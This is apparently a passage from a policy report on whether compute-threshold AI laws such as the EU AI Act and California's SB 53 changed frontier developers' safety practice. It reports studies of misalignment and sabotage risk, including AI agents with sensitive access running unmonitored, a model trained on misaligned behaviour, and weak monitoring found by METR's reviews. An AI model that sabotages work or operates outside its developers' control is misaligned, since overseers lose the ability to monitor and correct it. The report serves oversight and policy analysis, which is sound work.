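| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and liability for models' unintended actions |

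The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to compute. Its July text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, compute alone determined who was in the lowest of the bill's three tiers, while revenue and AI spending determined who had the heavier duties. It is unclear whether the December revision kept those tests.

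The triggers of the other two bills are less clear. Hashim and colleagues give no compute threshold for either, and neither does the SAFE AI Act's announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Compute could matter under the SAFE AI Act even if it isn't the trigger. The draft would let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which training compute is an obvious one.

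A threshold written into law could be hard to change. An earlier federal bill covered systems above 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the EU, by contrast, a change made by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object.

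Anthropic proposed a lower threshold, 10^25, in a draft bill it wrote that was circulating in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks has a point about the long run. At Clark's 2024 prices, a 10^25 training run costs about $7 million, not counting bugs and failed runs. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the cost will fall to about $1.9 million by 2028, which many start-ups could afford. But a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Lawmakers could combine the 10^25 threshold with a revenue test, as the states do at 10^26, so that start-ups would have few or no duties.

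While Congress debated, the White House moved towards more oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force President Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year after that deadline. It is unclear how the task force decides which companies count as frontier developers, or what happens to a developer that refuses to hire an auditor.

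The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the next Congress passed the act in June 2027, most of its measures would start around December 2028.

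## Whether the duties changed developers' safety practice

The compute-triggered laws in California and the EU clearly led developers to produce new documents. It is much harder to show that the laws made companies test more thoroughly, guard their models better or hold back a risky release, because the leading developers had already started many of these practices voluntarily.

### What would count as evidence

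The best evidence that a law changed a practice would meet four conditions:

- The practice began after lawmakers adopted the duty.
- The developer credits the law.
- Companies covered by the law adopted the practice more than others did.
- The practice affects how the company builds, tests or releases models, as well as what it writes about them.

Anthropic has provided such evidence, but for a voluntary rule. In its explanation of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It needed them for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that it activated in May 2025. No developer is known to have credited the EU AI Act or SB 53 with a safeguard in the same way.

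Comparing developers' practices before and after the duties began can mislead. Companies knew about the EU's 10^25 threshold about 20 months before the duties began, so some may have prepared early. Companies also influenced lawmakers. Anthropic believes that voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. When a law requires what companies already do, their compliance is weak evidence that the law changed their practice.

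Developers also had reasons besides the laws to change their safety practice. More capable models create risks that a company would want to test for anyway, and business customers ask about security before they buy. The 2026 incidents embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic into making changes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

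### Six practices before and after

The EU duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

| Practice | Before August 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic from September 2023; OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months | Compliance documents from Anthropic (December 2025) and OpenAI (May 2026) |
| Reports on models | System cards for many major releases | Anthropic's wider risk reports, after a pilot in October 2025 |
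| Outside evaluation | Voluntary government tests from 2024 | More reviews by METR; six METR staff inside Anthropic from October 2026 |
| Security of model weights | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic kept ASL-3 but dropped its commitment to a higher level |
| Assessment of internal use | No regular public reports | Anthropic's risk reports; METR's study of four companies; confidential summaries due in California |
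| Readiness to delay a release | Pledges to pause in some circumstances | Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 |

### Safety frameworks

The laws cannot explain why the leading companies have safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI did write separate compliance documents because of the laws, but most of the content of those documents did not result from the laws.

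Changes in which risks a developer's safety framework covers are better evidence that the laws influenced developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework. The EU Code and SB 53 together cover much the same subjects, and Google signed the Code. But these risks were also becoming more serious as models improved, so Google might have added them without a law.

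Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, but suggest it may have decided that these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. SB 53 and the Code still cover all of them, so the company has to address them in its compliance documents.

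The legal duty covering cyber operations continued after Anthropic's matching voluntary commitment ended, which is some of the best evidence that the laws made a difference. Cyber operations also mattered in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. It is unclear, however, whether the duty led Anthropic to run any cyber test it would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's old policy had never made cyber operations a formal risk category and listed them only as a capability under assessment.

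### Reports on models and internal use

Anthropic goes further in its risk reports than in its system cards. It assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it decided to proceed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations under the company's own policy. They published it in October 2025, after California adopted SB 53 but before the law took effect.

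Version 3.0 of the policy requires a risk report every three to six months. SB 53 sets a default of every three months for summaries on internal use, and the Code generally calls for updated model reports every six months. Williams and Freund find the contents of the risk reports broadly consistent with both laws. A company that must prepare this material for regulators can publish a version of it with modest extra work, so the laws may have made the reports easier to justify. But Anthropic traces the idea to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, before either set of duties began.

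The August 2026 report contained much more than the law required Anthropic to publish. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page report reveals that the company had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff already relied heavily on this unreleased system, Model 2, to write software and generate training data. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists some of the report's less flattering disclosures, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had in one case run without restrictions or monitoring, and that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

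SB 53 would have let Anthropic report its assessment of internal use only in a confidential summary to the state, so the legal minimum cannot explain why the company published so much. That requirement may have had more effect on companies that publish less, but outsiders cannot read what those companies send to California.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. The study began less than seven weeks after SB 53 took effect and covered a subject the law had just required companies to address. But SB 53 does not require companies to let outsiders study their internal use, so the timing is only weak evidence of the law's influence.

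In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still advising OpenAI to evaluate these risks before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company. SB 53 lets developers decide how thorough such checks are.

### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluation expanded more than any other practice, but the laws are not the most likely cause. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions.

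Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR had ten business days to test it through a connection that showed the model's reasoning. This was an outside check, but a preliminary one that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and scores on 212 benchmarks (METR 2026). METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

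Access improved considerably the following month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They received company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

The 2026 incidents are a more plausible cause of this change than the laws. Anthropic had already announced plans in late August to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents, and no compute-triggered law in force required Anthropic to embed outside evaluators. A company that can choose its evaluators can also leave one out, as Anthropic did with the UK AI Security Institute in Martino Lena's example.

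### Security of model weights

Anthropic introduced its main security improvements under its own policy in May 2025, before the EU or California duties began, and they remain in place. For more capable models, the policy used to require a higher standard, RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model. Version 3.0 of the policy instead recommends that standard for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet it if other developers don't.

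The EU AI Act and SB 53 both covered security when Anthropic weakened its security plans, but neither was specific enough to prevent the change.

Anthropic made further changes in August 2026, and this time it named the cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents the changes as a response to the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It attributes those incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The changes cover the security of Anthropic's tests and systems, not just the protection of weights. They meet the conditions for good evidence better than any change linked to a compute-triggered law, because Anthropic made them within about a month of disclosing the incidents and explained why.

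### Readiness to delay a release

Anthropic's old policy had appeared to promise that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. By then, SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks and the EU duties for almost seven months.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote, broadened in the policy's second version, that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. They still expected replacing the promise to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because breaking a clear public promise would have drawn more criticism than publishing a report that explains a risky decision.

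Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed some of the policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

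Competition was the other main reason. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, and add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force an expensive pause. They disliked the change at first, but concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

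Anthropic's stated fear of falling behind suggests that it did not expect SB 53 and the EU Act to make its rivals stop at the same level of danger. It wrote that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic had supported both SB 53 and the Code, so it had little reason to belittle them, though it did have an interest in blaming circumstances for an unpopular decision.

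A weaker version of the pause promise remains in the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed. It would delay a release only if the company found that its model failed criteria the company had written.

The Future of Life Institute's index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause by June 2026. Some of those changes may predate the duties, since the framework OpenAI had in place in late 2025 dated from that April. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

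There is no public record of a developer delaying a release because of SB 53 or the EU Act, although a company might do so without announcing it. Developers did restrict some releases in 2026 because of US government intervention. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their hacking abilities.

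### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

A detailed, honest safety document can still fail to show that a model is safe, and METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best available test of this. Anthropic's report covers three possible causes of catastrophe: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February but raised it to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

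Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

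METR's review was fairly short and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that safety frameworks work, because the models were not yet capable enough to test them. Limited capabilities will provide less protection as models improve. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and its report is far longer than anything SB 53 requires on internal use. If METR could not rule out misalignment from this report, California officials are unlikely to do so from a short summary.

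METR had raised similar concerns before. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting arguments weak. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the evidence for it inadequate. The pattern suggests that publishing a risk assessment exposes its faults but doesn't ensure that the company fixes them.

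In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. SB 53 leaves it to the developer to judge whether its models have crossed such a threshold.

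METR's access improved, but the public did not get the same information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of that evidence.

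The reviews still support one argument for mandatory disclosure. METR could identify weak steps in Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down, and METR learned more from the unredacted version. A regulator with enough expert staff could review every covered developer's reasoning in the same way. So far, the public record shows such reviews only where the company agreed to them.

### Independent scores

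The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of companies over time. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged the experts' grades. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the EU could impose fines.

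The Future of Life Institute gives the overall grades below, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The last column covers only safety frameworks.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
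| Z.ai | No | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Companies that signed the safety chapter average 1.59, and the others average 0.89. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already ahead in December, so the changes since then are more informative. None of the four signatories with two grades improved, and the grades of OpenAI and xAI fell. Of the four companies that did not sign, Meta improved, while the grades of Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. These grades give no sign that signing the Code improved a company's overall safety practice.

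The experts' grades are only a rough way to judge the laws, though. The experts also considered matters that these laws do not regulate, such as military contracts, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company could therefore improve a practice that the Code covers and still receive a lower grade. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which has publicly accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety framework.

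Older editions of the index show larger gains before SB 53 took effect. In 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post reproducing IEEE Spectrum coverage. By December 2025, OpenAI had reached C+ and Google DeepMind C. The EU duties had applied for only the last four months of that period, and neither company's overall grade has risen since.

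Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more narrowly, using 100 indicators of how companies build their models, how the models work and how people use them. In the first edition (2023), the best scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average in 2025 was 40, significantly lower than the previous year (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025).

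*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) completed its scoring before October 2025, so its results cannot show any effect of SB 53 and can show very little about the effect of the EU duties. They are more useful as a baseline, because they show that disclosure was getting worse while it was largely voluntary. Stanford HAI concluded that a company's transparency depended mainly on how much it chose to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives. If the laws work, the gap between companies should narrow in later editions, at least for disclosures about risk.

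### xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers

xAI had the most room to improve. It scored 14 out of 100 in Stanford's 2025 index, among the lowest results in that index's history. It published a final safety framework on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the EU duties began. It had released a draft that February, when the Seoul deadline fell, so the EU law may have helped to get the document finished but did not start the work.

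xAI signed the safety chapter and published a framework, but neither step seems to have changed its safety practice much. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If that is accurate, the thresholds have little practical effect.

Meta's case offers more support for California's law than for the EU's. In December 2025, Meta was among the companies with the worst grades on existential safety (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). By July 2026, it had published a more detailed safety framework and risen from sixth to fourth overall in the index, which also mentions the framework's provisions on loss of control, a risk that SB 53 covers. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so SB 53 is the more likely legal influence, provided Meta has trained a model above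 10^26 operations. But Meta was also trying to catch up with the leading developers, and more powerful models would have given it its own reasons to improve the framework.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published full safety frameworks by June 2026, and none of them is known to have trained a model above the threshold in California's SB 53. The other five companies in the index all have public frameworks, but they published them before Newsom signed the law, so the difference between the two groups predates it.

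Mistral and Z.ai had also promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, which shows that voluntary promises can be unreliable. Mistral then signed the Code, so it may have sent the AI Office a confidential framework that the index could not grade.

### The case that the laws mattered

The best case for the laws is that promises became binding and companies that had lagged behind published more. In California, the promises in a developer's framework are legally binding, but the developer decides which promises to include. Anthropic's pause pledge was in its voluntary policy, not its binding framework, so SB 53 did not prevent the company from dropping it.

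Voluntary policies can also change quickly. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. It published and explained version 3.0 voluntarily, so SB 53's requirement to justify changes would matter more for a company that wanted to change its promises quietly.

The claim about lagging companies is partly true. xAI finished its framework and Meta expanded one it already had, but Mistral and the Chinese developers in the index did not publish full frameworks. The laws' clearest effect has been to require covered developers to keep addressing certain subjects, even if they no longer want to.

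### The case that they did not

Sceptics can argue that the main practices predate the laws, that companies weakened their most demanding promises while the laws applied, and that incidents and government requests explain most of the real changes in 2026. The evidence on outside evaluation, security and delayed releases largely supports the sceptics.

Their argument is weakened by the possibility that a practice that existed before a law might not have survived without it. Stanford's scores were falling before SB 53 took effect, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In those conditions, a law that only stopped companies from abandoning their frameworks would have had an effect that a comparison of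 dates would miss.

That possibility is hard to test because SB 53 and the EU Act apply to the same leading developers, which leaves no similar company outside both laws for comparison. Chinese companies make a poor comparison group because their government regulates them differently and most published little to begin with.

Supporters can also argue that it is too early to judge. This is a good defence of the EU Act, because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, but a weaker one of SB 53, which has carried penalties since it took effect. Developers had good reason to take SB 53 seriously when they revised their policies in early 2026, yet Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause.
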